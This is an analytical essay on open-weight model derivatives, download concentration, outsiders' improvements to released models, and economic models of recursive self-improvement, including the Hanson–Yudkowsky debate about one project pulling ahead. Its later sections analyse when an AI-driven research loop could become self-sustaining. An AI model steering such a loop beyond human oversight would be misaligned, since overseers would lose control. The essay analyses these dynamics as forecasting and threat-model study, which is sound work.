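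The team also found that people seldom fine-tune one another's fine-tunes. Of 191,072 fine-tunes with a tagged parent, 40,922 (21%) had a parent that was itself a fine-tune. Some branches run to nearly 40 generations, as the Google memo would have predicted. But even the 21% figure overstates the amount of stacking, because companies often publish their chat models as fine-tunes of their own base models, so a hobbyist's fine-tune of Meta's chat version of Llama counts as second-generation.

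Laufer and colleagues then compared models by their metadata, which is the licence, languages, task and other details that Hugging Face records for each model. They scored two models as similar if their metadata shared the same terms, and gave rare terms more weight. Related models were much more alike than models picked at random. But siblings (fine-tunes of the same parent) resembled each other more than they resembled the parent. Random changes would produce the opposite result, because each sibling is one set of changes away from the parent and two sets away from the other sibling. The changes must therefore tend to go in the same direction.

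Derivatives usually list fewer languages than their parent models and tend towards English only. Many have a looser licence than the parent, sometimes apparently in breach of its terms. Derivatives' descriptions are about half as long as their parents', and around 30% include a note that software generated the text.

Suppose a company tags a model with ten languages and a restrictive licence. Two unrelated developers fine-tune it with the same popular program, and both list English and a permissive licence. Their records now match each other and differ from the parent's. The records would still match if one developer had spent weeks assembling medical data and the other's training had hardly changed the weights, as with many of the public LoRAs that Aharon and colleagues examined.

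Laufer and colleagues did not examine the weights, and they could link only models whose uploaders had filled in the tag. They also treated each size of a model as a separate family, so two sizes of Qwen released together counted as unrelated.

### Comparing the weights

*Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (2024) found that more than 60% of models on Hugging Face had no information about their parent models. It proposed reconstructing the family trees from the models' weights, which tend to differ more between more distant relatives.

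*modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) describes a tool that compares models using a small sample of each one's weights. One of its measures is the cosine, which is 1 when two sets of weights point in the same direction and about 0 when they are unrelated. A 4-bit copy of Mistral 7B scored 0.998 against the original and 0.003 against an unrelated model of the same shape. Fine-tunes of a shared base typically score 0.99 or more against one another, so almost every derivative looks like a copy by this measure.

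The result reverses if one subtracts the base model first and compares only the changes to the weights. Changes from separate training runs are nearly orthogonal (their cosine is close to 0), so almost every derivative looks original. This is weak evidence of different ideas, because with billions of weights, even two random changes will almost always be nearly orthogonal. Two people who follow the same recipe on similar data could make changes that look unrelated and end up with models that behave almost identically. Neither study checked whether the models succeed and fail on the same questions, which is necessary to tell whether the attempts were independent.

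Comparing weights is a much better way to catch copies. In 2024, people who compared weights found that Reflection-70B, which its maker had advertised as a breakthrough fine-tune, did not live up to the claims. That year, others showed that Llama3-V was largely a copy of an existing model.

Some disputes over a model's origin are harder to settle. In July 2025 an anonymous group reported a correlation of 0.927 between patterns in the attention weights of Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B, while unrelated models usually score between 0.3 and 0.7. Huawei denied that its model came from Qwen. *Who Built This Model?* (2026) found that existing similarity measures can fail even on the simple question of whether two models share an origin.

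None of these comparisons can detect distillation. If ten teams trained ten different base models on the same teacher model's answers, the weights would look unrelated even though the models had learned the same habits and mistakes.

None of these works reports how many uploads on Hugging Face are duplicates, but there are signs that the number is large. By the summer of 2026 Qwen had 151,448 derivatives by Hugging Face's count, about half of Alibaba's figure, according to Constellation Research. The third-largest source of derivatives, after Qwen and Google's models, was Unsloth, which mostly publishes quantized and ready-to-fine-tune copies of other companies' models.

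### Who gets the downloads

Longpre and colleagues used Hugging Face's internal download records from June 2020 to August 2025, counting at most one download per user per day. They dropped the million or so models with fewer than 200 downloads. The 851,000 that remained accounted for 97.6% of all downloads.

Companies' share of downloads fell from 69% in the years up to 2022 to 37% in 2025, while individual users' share rose from about 17% to 39%. These figures may overstate the shift of power to the community, because some of the most popular newcomers mainly repackage other people's models. Three such groups, lmstudio-community, comfy and mlx-community, accounted for over 22% of recent downloads. They convert models into formats that particular programs can run, often quantizing them. Many people could not run the models without this work, but it is not intended to make the models more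 capable.

Longpre and colleagues measured concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), which economists use to judge how much a few firms dominate a market. The index is the sum of the firms' squared market shares. A monopoly scores 1, and a market of ten equal firms scores 0.1. It is also the probability that two downloads picked at random go to the same firm.

In this invented market of 100 downloads, A and B train their own models, while C and D only repackage A's.

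| Uploader | Downloads | Share squared | Whose base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 0.25 | A |
| B | 10 | 0.01 | B |
| C | 30 | 0.09 | A |
| D | 10 | 0.01 | A |

The index is 0.36 if each download counts toward its uploader. If each counts toward its base model instead, A has 90% of the market and B has 10%, so the index is 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82. The same downloads look fairly spread out by the first method and close to a monopoly by the second. Longpre and colleagues used both methods in different parts of their analysis.

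In 2021 the index was about 0.3 for developers and 0.6 for countries. (Longpre and colleagues don't say clearly which figure is which, but the higher one must be for countries, since grouping developers by country can only raise the index.) It fell as hobbyists took up Stable Diffusion from late 2022, and dropped steeply in early 2024. It began to rise again in 2025, when DeepSeek and Qwen together took 14% of recent downloads. Longpre and colleagues suggest a cycle in which a new technology draws in many developers and then a few leaders consolidate. That may be right, but one fall and the beginning of one rise are weak evidence for a cycle.

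The index can also measure how concentrated the attempts themselves are. The 191,072 fine-tunes that Laufer and colleagues studied form about 18.3 billion possible pairs, of which 119.8 million share a parent. Two fine-tunes picked at random therefore have the same parent about 0.7% of the time, as they would if fine-tunes were spread evenly over some 150 models.

Concentration is much higher by model family. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) found that Qwen models were the parents of 69% of new derivatives of leading language models in February 2026, up from 1% in January 2024. Llama's share was 11%. Qwen's share alone makes the index at least 0.48. The report left out copies in the common formats for running models locally, so repackaging explains little of this. The two figures cover different kinds of models and different dates, but they are compatible because Alibaba, which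 makes Qwen, has released more than 460 models and people spread their work across them.

### Downloads in 2025 and 2026

China has overtaken the United States in every recent count, though the size of its lead depends on the method.

| Count | What it covers | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longpre and colleagues | New models of all kinds, August 2024 to August 2025 | 17.1% | 15.8% |
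| The Decoder | New models of all kinds, 2025 | 44.2% | 27.9% |
| Hugging Face | All models, year to March 2026 | 41% | – |
| Lambert and Brand | About 1,500 leading language models, November 2023 to March 2026 | 56% | 36% |

In the first row, individual users and online groups with no home country account for another 58%, much of it presumably repackaged Chinese and American models. Those two categories shrink to 21% in The Decoder's table, which probably attributes more downloads of repackaged models to the original developers. The table also puts China's 2025 downloads at 2.7 billion, more than the 2.2 billion that Longpre and colleagues counted worldwide over five years, so it probably includes many of the repeated and automatic downloads that they removed.

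Lambert and Brand counted 942 million downloads of Qwen models and 476 million of Llama models by March 2026. In February 2026 alone, Qwen models had 154 million downloads, more than twice as many as the next eight organisations' models combined. Fortune reported 418 million downloads for Google and 227 million for Meta in 2026 up to mid-August.

These figures mostly reflect small models. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters made up about three-quarters of the downloads that Lambert and Brand tracked, and automated software tests inflate their download counts. Among models with more than 250 billion parameters, DeepSeek led with 47% of downloads. The open-weight models that do best at research tasks today, such as Kimi K3, are far above 250 billion parameters, so Qwen's popularity is a poor guide to whose weights people would use for an improvement loop.

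Hugging Face's summer 2026 report found that 1.5% of the site's 2.96 million model pages received 99.2% of downloads, according to news.baeke.info (2026). Hugging Face had written in March that the top 200 models account for 49.6% of downloads. The March report probably oversimplified a finding by Longpre and colleagues, who give the same percentage for the 2,875 models that were in the top 200 in at least one week.

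### The best of many attempts

If fine-tuning results are independent and normally distributed, the best of 100 attempts will on average be about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 10,000 about 3.9. Making 100 times as many attempts therefore improves the best result by only about 1.3 standard deviations on average.

Attempts on one base model are not independent, however. If the base never learned much chemistry, every fine-tune of it will probably be poor at chemistry. A simple way to represent this is to divide each result into a shared part, S, and an individual part, E:

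result = √ρ · S + √(1 − ρ) · E

Both parts have a standard deviation of 1, and ρ is the correlation between any two attempts. The shared part raises or lowers every attempt together, so more attempts can improve only the individual part. The lead of the best attempt is therefore multiplied by √(1 − ρ), which is one half if ρ is 0.75.

| Attempts | Lead if independent | Lead if correlated at 0.75 | Independent attempts that would do as well |
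|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.5 | 1.25 | 6 |
| 10,000 | 3.9 | 1.9 | 23 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9 | 2.4 | 80 |

At this correlation, 10,000 people working on one base model would do about as well as 23 people whose attempts were independent, so the exact number of derivatives matters little. Even if all of Qwen's derivatives were independent, having 300,000 instead of 150,000 would change the expected lead by less than 0.2 standard deviations.

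If derivatives' scores on a test have a standard deviation of two points, going from 100 correlated attempts to 10,000 raises the expected best score by about 1.3 points. Moving from LLaMA-7B to LLaMA-13B added 11.8 points on MMLU before any fine-tuning. The 1.3-point gain also overstates the real improvement, because some of the top model's lead in any long ranking comes from luck in the scoring.

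The 0.75 figure is only an illustration. None of these studies measured how strongly derivatives' results are correlated, though shared base models, public datasets, teacher models and training software all raise the correlation.

If 10,000 people split their work evenly over ten equally good and unrelated base models, the best result would have a lead of about 3 standard deviations instead of 1.9, because there would be ten chances at a good shared part. Most new derivatives come from Qwen, so the community gets less of this benefit than its size suggests. If one base is clearly better than the other nine, though, people are right to concentrate on it.

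The normal distribution may also be the wrong choice, because it makes extreme results very rare, while research occasionally produces something like Muon, which was worth far more than a typical speedrun record. If an improvement twice as large were instead eight times as rare, 100 times as many attempts would make the best improvement about 4.6 times as large, compared with 1.5 times under the normal distribution. The benefit of more attempts therefore depends on whether fine-tuning has rare, very large successes. The LLaMA fine-tunes show little sign of them on broad tests, but the speedrun suggests that work on training methods might produce them.

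Picking one model also discards whatever the others learned. Merging models could in principle keep some of it, but merged models account for a small share of downloads, and that share had shrunk by 2025.

### Why repeated work can still be useful

Repeated checks make mistakes easier to find. If one checker has a 20% chance of noticing that a published result is wrong, the chance that at least one of ten independent checkers will notice is 89% (1 − 0.8¹⁰). Volunteers exposed the problems with Reflection-70B and Llama3-V through repeated checks. In the Pangu dispute, the anonymous group's analysis disappeared from the web, and according to Bin Adil and Aamir, no neutral party was able to rerun the numbers. A few copies of the code would have made the disagreement much easier to resolve. But checkers who all rely on the same flawed test will miss the same mistakes, as users of the Open LLM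 Leaderboard did until somebody compared its MMLU scores with Meta's.

Much of what looks redundant on a general benchmark is local adaptation. A small firm that fine-tunes Qwen on Swiss tenancy law may get the model it needs even if that model doesn't beat every other Qwen derivative on MMLU. Hugging Face found that people mostly use models and datasets in the region where they were developed, partly because these suit local languages. It also describes specialised communities that keep using and building on models with modest download counts. However, the drift towards English that Laufer and colleagues found suggests that adaptation to other languages is a smaller part of the activity than one might hope.

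Extra copies also make the weights hard to lose. Meta's takedown requests did not remove LLaMA from the internet, and an archive copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5 was among the ten most downloaded new models in the last year of Longpre and colleagues' data. But copies also preserve faults. If Qwen2.5's pretraining data did contain questions from MATH-500, every derivative of the model started with the same inflated score. Existing copies of Qwen also would not replace the next version if Alibaba decided not to release it.

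## What the cases have in common and where they differ

Quantization, LoRA, instruction tuning, the DeepSeek-R1 reproductions and the speedrun are a better guide to how fast outsiders improve released models than the number of derivatives, because people recorded dates, prices and test results for each. For the speedrun, the table counts the time to the first result from Karpathy's baseline, because the contest did not begin with a release of weights.

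| | Quantization | LoRA | Instruction tuning | R1 reproductions | Speedrun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First result | 7 days after the leak | Within 15 days of the leak | 10 days after the leak | 4 days after R1, in a toy task | 9 days after the baseline |
| Kind of improvement | Cheaper access | Cheaper fine-tuning | Elicitation | Mostly elicitation, specialised in mathematics | Cheaper pretraining |
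| Cost of one attempt | A few GPU-hours at most | Hours to a day on one GPU | $100 to $600 | Under $30 to about $4,500 | About $1 |
| How people checked results | Perplexity against the original | Standard tests, but few checks on public add-ons | Ratings by people or GPT-4 | Tests with checkable answers, one with only 30 questions | Fixed target, public code, repeated runs |
| What came from a funded lab | LLaMA's weights | Base weights; the method, from Microsoft | LLaMA's weights; OpenAI models' answers | Qwen's weights; DeepSeek's method and R1's reasoning | Some techniques, such as Gemma 2's softcap |
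| Did the gain outlive the next base model? | Yes, as a method | Yes, as a method, but not the add-ons | Mostly no | Mostly no | Yes, as methods |

### Cost, checking and speed

Attempts were cheap in all five cases, so the table alone can't show that low cost made the work fast. The R1 reproductions are a better test because outsiders tried to copy DeepSeek's work at several scales. TinyZero's work on a number puzzle took four days and cost under $30. The Independent's *DeepSeek AI replicated for just $30 using Countdown game* badly oversold that result.

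Copying DeepSeek's distilled 32B model took longer. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) lists two models from other teams that had matched its 72.6% on AIME 2024 by May, with scores of 73.0% and 72.7%. Nobody in the community seems to have finished a copy of R1 itself, which would cost much more. The harder targets also cost more to copy, so this comparison can't separate the effect of cost from that of difficulty.

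Weak checking did not slow developers down. Alpaca, Vicuna and Koala all appeared within five weeks of the leak, with ratings as their main evidence. Gudibande and colleagues did not show until May that this kind of training had barely improved knowledge or programming. Where checking was better, people could trust a result enough to build on it.

Even the speedrun's checks had a gap, because Jordan waived the statistical test for changes that only made the code run faster. A contributor later found that two records from 2025, and probably two more, had ended at an average loss of 3.281 instead of 3.28. Jordan attributed this small error to a change of his own and let the records stand. The R1 projects were less careful. Zhang and colleagues report that few of them described properly removing test questions from their training data, and that several popular datasets contained some MATH-500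 questions.

### Which gains lasted

The lasting gains were methods. Developers carried llama.cpp and LoRA over to each new family of models, and Moonshot used Muon for Kimi K2. Many of the speedrun's methods also worked on a larger model with little extra effort. In January 2025 Jordan applied the techniques found at 124 million parameters to a 350-million-parameter model, cutting its training time from 5.8 hours to 29 minutes. This was a 12-fold speedup, compared with 15-fold at the original size.

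Karpathy's nanochat project has adopted many of the same techniques. Karpathy, quoted by Willison (2026) in January, said that training a model slightly better than GPT-2 cost about $73, compared with roughly $43,000 in 2019. *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* estimates that chips became about 11 times cheaper per operation between 2019 and 2024. Better methods, data and software would then account for the remaining factor of roughly 50, and only some of those improvements came from the speedrun.

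Elicitation lost its value much sooner. A fine-tune applies only to the weights it was trained on, and the developer of the next base model can do the same work before releasing it. Meta released Llama 2 with its own chat version four months after Alpaca, and Alibaba had a reasoning version of Qwen3 by July 2025. Outsiders could still reuse their datasets and scripts on newer models, but they had less reason to.

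No outsiders in the five cases made a released model clearly better across unrelated tasks without a stronger base model. R1 comes closest to being an exception, because it was much better overall than V3 and needed no new pretraining run. But DeepSeek is a funded lab, and the outsiders who copied its method at a small scale improved their models mostly at competition mathematics. The speedrun isn't an exception, because its contributors found ways to make base models with less compute.

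### The memo's six claims

Fortune (2023) named the author of the memo that Patel and Ahmad published as Luke Sernau, an engineer at Google.

1. The quality gap is closing fast. This is partly borne out. Open-weight models have usually been only a few months behind closed ones. However, companies that pretrain their own models did most of the catching up. Sernau was also wrong that the best fine-tuned models of spring 2023 were "already largely indistinguishable from ChatGPT". Raters often couldn't tell them apart, but the models did much worse on factual questions.

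2. Cheap updates stack. This is partly borne out too. Strangers' fine-tunes gained very little when people added them together, and sometimes did harm. But Sernau was right that a base model can keep improving without a full new run, as DeepSeek showed with V3, though at far more than $100 an update. He also advised using distillation to keep an old model's abilities when a new architecture made its weights unusable. DeepSeek's distilled versions of R1 later relied on the same idea.

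3. Fast iteration on small models beats size. The evidence is against this one, starting with the QLoRA experiments, where a larger LLaMA beat every fine-tune of a smaller one on MMLU. Sernau had models of under 20 billion parameters in mind, whereas Alibaba's largest open-weight model has 2.4 trillion, according to NVIDIA's *GB300 NVL72*. Small models did turn out to be a cheap place to look for methods, as Muon showed.

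4. Small, curated datasets can replace large ones. This holds for post-training, up to a point. Zhang and colleagues collected results from teams that had fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models with 32 billion parameters on worked reasoning. A set of 817 examples brought the AIME score to 57.1%, about 17,000 brought it to 63.3%, and about 79,000 to 73.0%. A set of 1.4 million did no better, at 72.7%. For pretraining the claim is much weaker. *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* suggests that better text reduced the amount needed by a factor of two to four, and reproducing the largest GPT-2 still took almost 30 billion tokens.

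5. The community no longer depends on LLaMA. It did when Sernau wrote this. Vicuna, Koala and Guanaco all came out after Cerebras-GPT, the model he thought had ended the dependence, and all three started from LLaMA. The claim has since come true in a narrow sense, because most new derivatives of leading language models are now based on Qwen. Of the 15 reinforcement learning projects that Zhang and colleagues list alongside DeepSeek's own, at least 13 started from a Qwen model or from DeepSeek's distilled version of one. The community has changed suppliers, so this is only partly borne out.

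6. Whoever owns the ecosystem gains most. This is the claim that has held up best. Google itself later released the Gemma family of open-weight models, much as Sernau had recommended, although nothing shows that the memo was the reason. R1 had 10.9 million downloads by the time Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* came out, and Hugging Face's *One Year Since the “DeepSeek Moment”* (2026) traces much of the Chinese open-source community's progress in 2025 back to its release. But Meta lost its lead to Alibaba within three years, and downloads don't show how much money either company made. Moonshot and Z.ai also got Muon free from a project that neither of them owned.

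Sernau was right about the speed of adoption as well, even though several of his dates were wrong. Outside developers took a week to quantize LLaMA and a day to quantize Kimi K3. His description of outsiders exploring the possibilities "breadth-first" fits the evidence less well, because so many of them modify the same few base models.

### The failures nobody remembers

These cases are in the table because they became famous, and they became famous because something worked quickly. Suppose outsiders start 100 projects after a release and five produce something striking within a month. People would remember the same five if there had been 20 projects or 2,000, so the famous cases can't show how likely a new project is to succeed. The times in the table's first row also come from the quickest teams, and a typical team probably took longer.

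Failed projects leave little trace. Open R1's news list just stops, and a smaller team might never have kept one. Prime Intellect is a rare exception because it published the logs of its agents' speedrun runs, most of which were unsuccessful, along with the new ideas the agents couldn't make work. Even these logs may make some ideas look worse than they are, because the agents sometimes gave up on a new optimizer after testing it without first adjusting the learning rate.

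The community's share of the R1 work is also hard to determine. ByteDance, Tencent, StepFun and Xiaomi, which have far more money than a university group or a hobbyist, all contributed models or datasets that Zhang and colleagues describe. Anyone who counts every reproduction as the work of outsiders with small budgets will overestimate what such people can do.

The burst of 2023 is also problematic as evidence because it drew on a backlog of published methods. LoRA, GPTQ and Self-Instruct, the project behind Alpaca's method, were all older than LLaMA. In March 2023, outsiders had, for the first time, open weights good enough to make these methods really worth using. Much of their work in those weeks applied other people's inventions, so the pace reflects the size of the backlog as well as how fast they could come up with new ideas.

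The speedrun gives a rough idea of how much a backlog can distort the rate. Between May 2024 and June 2026, when Wang (2026) reported a time of 77.34 seconds, training became 35 times faster, or nearly six times per year. But the contest's target was a model in the style of GPT-2, which OpenAI trained in 2019. *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* therefore spreads the gain over the seven years from 2019 to 2026, which gives about 1.6 times per year.

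Contributors kept finding new methods after the backlog ran out, though each saved much less time than the early changes had. Many of the improvements from the second half of 2025 had not appeared anywhere outside the project, according to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*.

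## What the record predicts for many holders of research-capable models

People had nearly all the ideas and wrote nearly all the code in the 2023 work on LLaMA and in the R1 reproductions. If a released model can do that work, everyone who downloads it gets a researcher they can copy. This matters most where skilled labour was the main expense, as it was in the NanoGPT speedrun. METR, a research group that measures what AI systems can do, interviewed two of the most active contributors and estimated that each 1% speedup took about 16 hours of work, according to The Decoder. METR stresses that this figure is very uncertain. At $150 an hour, the labour costs around $2,500, while a training run costs about a dollar. Most of the hours went into ideas that failed. Agents have made only small contributions to the contest so far, but labour is clearly the cost that better agents would cut.

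Anyone who downloads a model needs chips to run each copy, and more chips to run the experiments it proposes. Funded labs, which employ far more researchers than any group of volunteers, still use most of their computing for experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI used only 10% of its 2024 research computing for final training runs.

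Trustworthy tests would be scarce too, and more holders would make the shortage worse. Suppose holders publish 1,000 changes to a model in a month, and 20 of them really help. A test that passes 95% of the useful changes and 5% of the useless ones would approve 19 useful changes and 49 useless ones, so anyone who adopted them all would get mostly useless changes. A second, independent test of those 68 would leave about 18 useful changes and two or three useless ones, but repeating a contaminated test would not help.

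The next base model would still need somebody to pay for its chips, even if agents made pretraining cheaper.

### A toy model of many improvement loops

How much a group of holders can achieve depends on how many there are, how much work each does and how much of that work overlaps. The illustrative formula below combines these factors, but nobody has fitted it to data on AI research.

progress per month ∝ (φNe)^λ

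N is the number of holders, and e is each holder's research input, which combines people, copies of the model and chips. φ is the share of the work that doesn't duplicate somebody else's. The exponent λ, which is between 0 and 1, describes the loss from working in parallel. Doubling the input doubles progress if λ is 1, but raises it by only 41% if λ is 0.5.

Suppose a funded lab has an input of 10,000 and each holder has an input of 1. If one unit is a server with eight GPUs, the lab has 80,000 GPUs. The table gives the speed of progress for three values of λ, with a lone holder's speed set to 1 in each column.

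| | φNe | λ = 0.2 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Funded lab | 10,000 | 6.3 | 100 | 1,585 |
| 1,000 holders who share everything | 1,000 | 4.0 | 32 | 251 |
| 1,000 holders, nine-tenths duplicated | 100 | 2.5 | 10 | 40 |
| Lone holder | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

At λ = 0.5, the lab progresses about three times as fast as a thousand holders who share everything, and ten times as fast as a thousand who mostly repeat one another's work. Matching the lab would take 10,000 holders if they duplicated no work and 100,000 if nine-tenths of their work were duplicated, whatever the value of λ.

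A low λ favours the holders, because the lab then gains little from its size. Economists call these diminishing returns "stepping on toes". Sequeira and Neves (2020), in *Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge*, pooled earlier estimates of λ and found an average of about 0.2, with some evidence of publication bias. Estimates tended to be higher in studies that measured research input by labour. These estimates cover research in general, so λ for AI research could be quite different. The value of 0.5 is a round-number assumption.

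Taken literally, a λ of 0.2 would mean that one person with one server progresses at a sixth of the speed of a lab with 10,000 servers. That can't be right for pretraining, since a server with eight GPUs would need more than 14 years to repeat LLaMA-65B's training run. The formula doesn't include a minimum size for a useful experiment, so it overstates what small holders can do when there is such a minimum.

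The formula may also count duplication twice. Researchers in the studies that Sequeira and Neves pooled presumably repeated some of one another's work, so the pooled λ already includes ordinary duplication. φ should cover only the extra duplication among people who don't coordinate. The row that assumes nine-tenths duplication may therefore be too pessimistic, at least for holders who publish what they try.

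### Copies that think alike

There are also reasons to expect a lot of duplicated work. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Epoch AI economist Trammell (2026) points out that two copies of the same idea are worth no more than one. A factory can double its output by doubling its inputs, but doubling the inputs to research may not double its value. Trammell adds that instances of one model share their biases, so a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than an Einstein and a Bohr.

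Many holders of one popular model would be in this position. If they all ask it how to improve its own training, they will probably get similar suggestions. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an agent that optimises an algorithm to a robot picking apples, and cites several researchers who think agents so far reach only the low ones. If so, many copies of the same model would find the same easy improvements. The community's reliance on Qwen would make this overlap worse.

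Holders could reduce the overlap by giving their agents different instructions, tools and data. *Academia x Industry* (2026) expects parallel teams that run Karpathy-style loops on the same type of program to end up with different skills, strategies and prompts, and recommends combining them. It also warns that parallel efforts may rediscover the same innovations. A public log of failed experiments would help more than most measures, because contributors to the speedrun spent most of their time on experiments that others could repeat without knowing they had failed.

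Trammell's larger objection is that the formula allows arbitrarily fast progress with enough researchers, because (φNe)^λ grows without limit as N grows, however small λ is. Trammell thinks only a limited number of researchers can do useful work at any given moment. Some experiments have to wait for the results of others, and somebody has to divide the work and combine the results. Better tools for coordinating agents raise the limit, and inventing those tools is itself research.

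Automated researchers may be much easier to coordinate than people, because they can start from identical weights and share code and logs without the years of training people need. Trammell expects a large one-time increase in how many can work together. A company that controls all its agents could probably benefit from that increase sooner than a thousand strangers.

### Publishing helps the lab too

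The lab can read whatever the holders publish, which the table doesn't account for. If a thousand holders share everything and none of it duplicates the lab's own work, the lab's input rises from 10,000 to 11,000. At λ = 0.5, the lab's speed rises from 100 to 105 while the holders' stays at 32, so sharing slightly increases the lab's lead.

If the lab also published everything, both sides would have an input of 11,000 and would progress at the same speed. Closed labs have little reason to publish. Funded labs that release weights sometimes publish their methods, as DeepSeek did with GRPO, and much of what outsiders achieved in 2025 followed from that. The holders' speed therefore depends more on how open a few companies are than on how many holders there are.

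A well-funded start-up with an input of 1,000 also matches the combined input of a thousand hobbyists, without needing them to coordinate. If research-capable weights are available to everyone, companies of that size probably gain the most from them.

### The 2008 debate about one project pulling ahead

In his Google memo, Sernau expected many people making cheap improvements to outpace any single company. Economist Robin Hanson had defended a related view in a late 2008 debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky on the blog *Overcoming Bias*. Both took seriously the possibility that machines might one day bring much faster growth, but they disagreed about whether one project could get so far ahead that everyone else stopped mattering.

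Hanson argued that farming and industry each sped up growth enormously, but the people who started these changes did not end up owning the world, because others copied them or traded with them. In his view, most innovation consists of many small improvements made in many places, and intelligence depends more on a lot of accumulated knowledge than on a few brilliant design ideas. He therefore expected projects that exchanged parts and knowledge to outgrow a project that did not share.

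Yudkowsky thought past growth was a poor guide, because farmers and engineers could never redesign the minds doing the inventing. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) summarises his account of recursive self-improvement as a process that raises a system's capacity to improve itself, not just its performance on some task. He compared the process to a nuclear pile, in which a chain reaction dies away just below the critical point and grows explosively just above it. He thought it would grow at a steady pace that people could follow only if returns diminished by a peculiar amount. Human brains are built much like chimpanzee brains, which suggested to him that a few design changes can make an enormous difference, and that a small team might find them first.

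The record since 2023 supports Hanson on several points. Ideas leaked quickly, dozens of organisations contributed to the methods that leading models now use, and open-weight models have stayed within months of closed ones. The record counts against Yudkowsky's small-team scenario, because nobody has built a leading model without enormous amounts of computing. But it doesn't test his main argument, about what happens once the software does most of the research, because no project in these cases had reached that point.

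Hanson's argument also supports the memo less than it first appears to. He defended an economy of many competing and trading organisations, including large ones. A world with five or ten well-matched companies would fit his view, even if the people who modify their released weights added very little.

### When a software loop feeds itself

Cunningham and colleagues give a way to say where Yudkowsky's critical point would lie. They define self-sustaining acceleration as progress in AI capabilities that speeds up with no growth in outside inputs such as staff and chips. Whether it happens depends on three quantities, each of which measures how strongly one thing responds to another. Acceleration sustains itself if

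(return to research) × (response of research effort to capability) × (response of capability to efficiency) > 1

Growth slows over time if the product is below 1, continues at a constant rate if it is exactly 1, and speeds up if it is above 1.

Efficiency here means how little computing a model needs to reach a given level of capability. The return to research is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research input. Cunningham and colleagues assume that both roughly triple every year, so the return is 1. They measure capability with Epoch AI's Capabilities Index and find that one more point takes about 15% more effective computing. For the loop to sustain itself, a model that is one point better must therefore make research about 15% more productive.

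They estimate the actual figure at about 9% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI sped up engineers at all. Anthropic staff have since reported that Claude makes them four times as productive. A fourfold gain spread evenly over 16 points is ln 4 ÷ 16, or about 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues consider the fourfold claim very likely an overestimate. Technical workers surveyed by METR reported gains of between 1.4 and 2 times, which would give 2% to 4% per point.

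That looks reassuring only for some values of the return to research, and estimates of it vary widely. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024) gives 0.825 for computer chess, the field with the best data, and ranges as wide as 0.5 to 3.7 for reinforcement learning.

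| Return to research | Productivity gain needed per index point |
|---|---|
| 0.825 (computer chess) | 19% |
| 1 (Cunningham and colleagues) | 15% |
| 1.2 (low estimate for AI research) | 13% |
| 1.9 (high estimate for AI research) | 8% |

Only the highest return combined with the fourfold claim would already put the loop slightly above the threshold. The gain per point has probably also been rising. Cunningham and colleagues note that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2 did. Chan and colleagues, who include OpenAI and Anthropic staff, judge that newer systems are likely approaching the threshold. Two members of Cunningham's team wrote in a note for METR (2026) that the calibration is "very loose" and that they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

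These numbers describe a lab that can train new models. Someone who only holds released weights has a weaker feedback loop, because a better pretraining method doesn't improve a model that has already been trained. Suppose outsiders' discoveries raise the capability of the model they are using by only a third as much as they would in a lab. The gain they need per point then triples, from 15% to 46%. A group of holders could be far below the threshold while the labs are above it.

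### Spurts that run out

A loop can also accelerate for a while and then stall. Cunningham and colleagues expect agents to help most where results are easy to check, such as in making models run faster or drawing out abilities they already have. New architectures are harder to check. If agents speed up only some parts of the work, the other parts will increasingly limit overall progress.

Suppose reaching some level of ability takes 50 hours of pretraining and 50 hours of post-training, and agents halve the post-training time every month. The total falls from 100 hours to 75, then to about 63 and 56, but it can never go below 50. The monthly drop shrinks from 25% in the first month to less than 2% in the sixth. A forecast based on only the first two months would greatly overestimate later gains.

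Holders of released weights are especially exposed to this because most of the tasks they can check with few resources are post-training and efficiency tasks. The early gains on a research-capable model could therefore be very large and still be a poor guide to how capable its descendants would be a year later.

### Experiments as the limit

The argument that software feedback will fizzle out usually relies on computing for experiments. Economists describe two inputs that need each other with a formula such as

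speed = (½C^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here C is computing for experiments and L is research labour, both set to 1 today, and a more negative ρ means that the two substitute less well for each other. If C stays fixed and L grows without limit, the speed approaches ½^(1/ρ). With ρ = −0.2 that is 32 times today's speed, close to the cap of about 30 that Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* gives for this value. With ρ = −0.5 the cap is 4, and with ρ = −1 it is 2. Nobody knows which value is right, and Cunningham and colleagues describe the one attempt to estimate it as inconclusive.

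Even a cap of 4 would be a huge change for a lab, but the gain depends on how close a developer already is to the cap. A hobbyist with a single GPU already has plenty of labour per chip. A frontier lab has thousands of researchers but far more chips, so it can make better use of extra labour. Chan and colleagues estimate that once models reach expert level at today's running costs, one frontier developer's chips could run the equivalent of millions of top researchers. Someone with one server could run a handful. Copyable labour therefore favours whoever has the most chips per person, the opposite of what the memo's argument would suggest.

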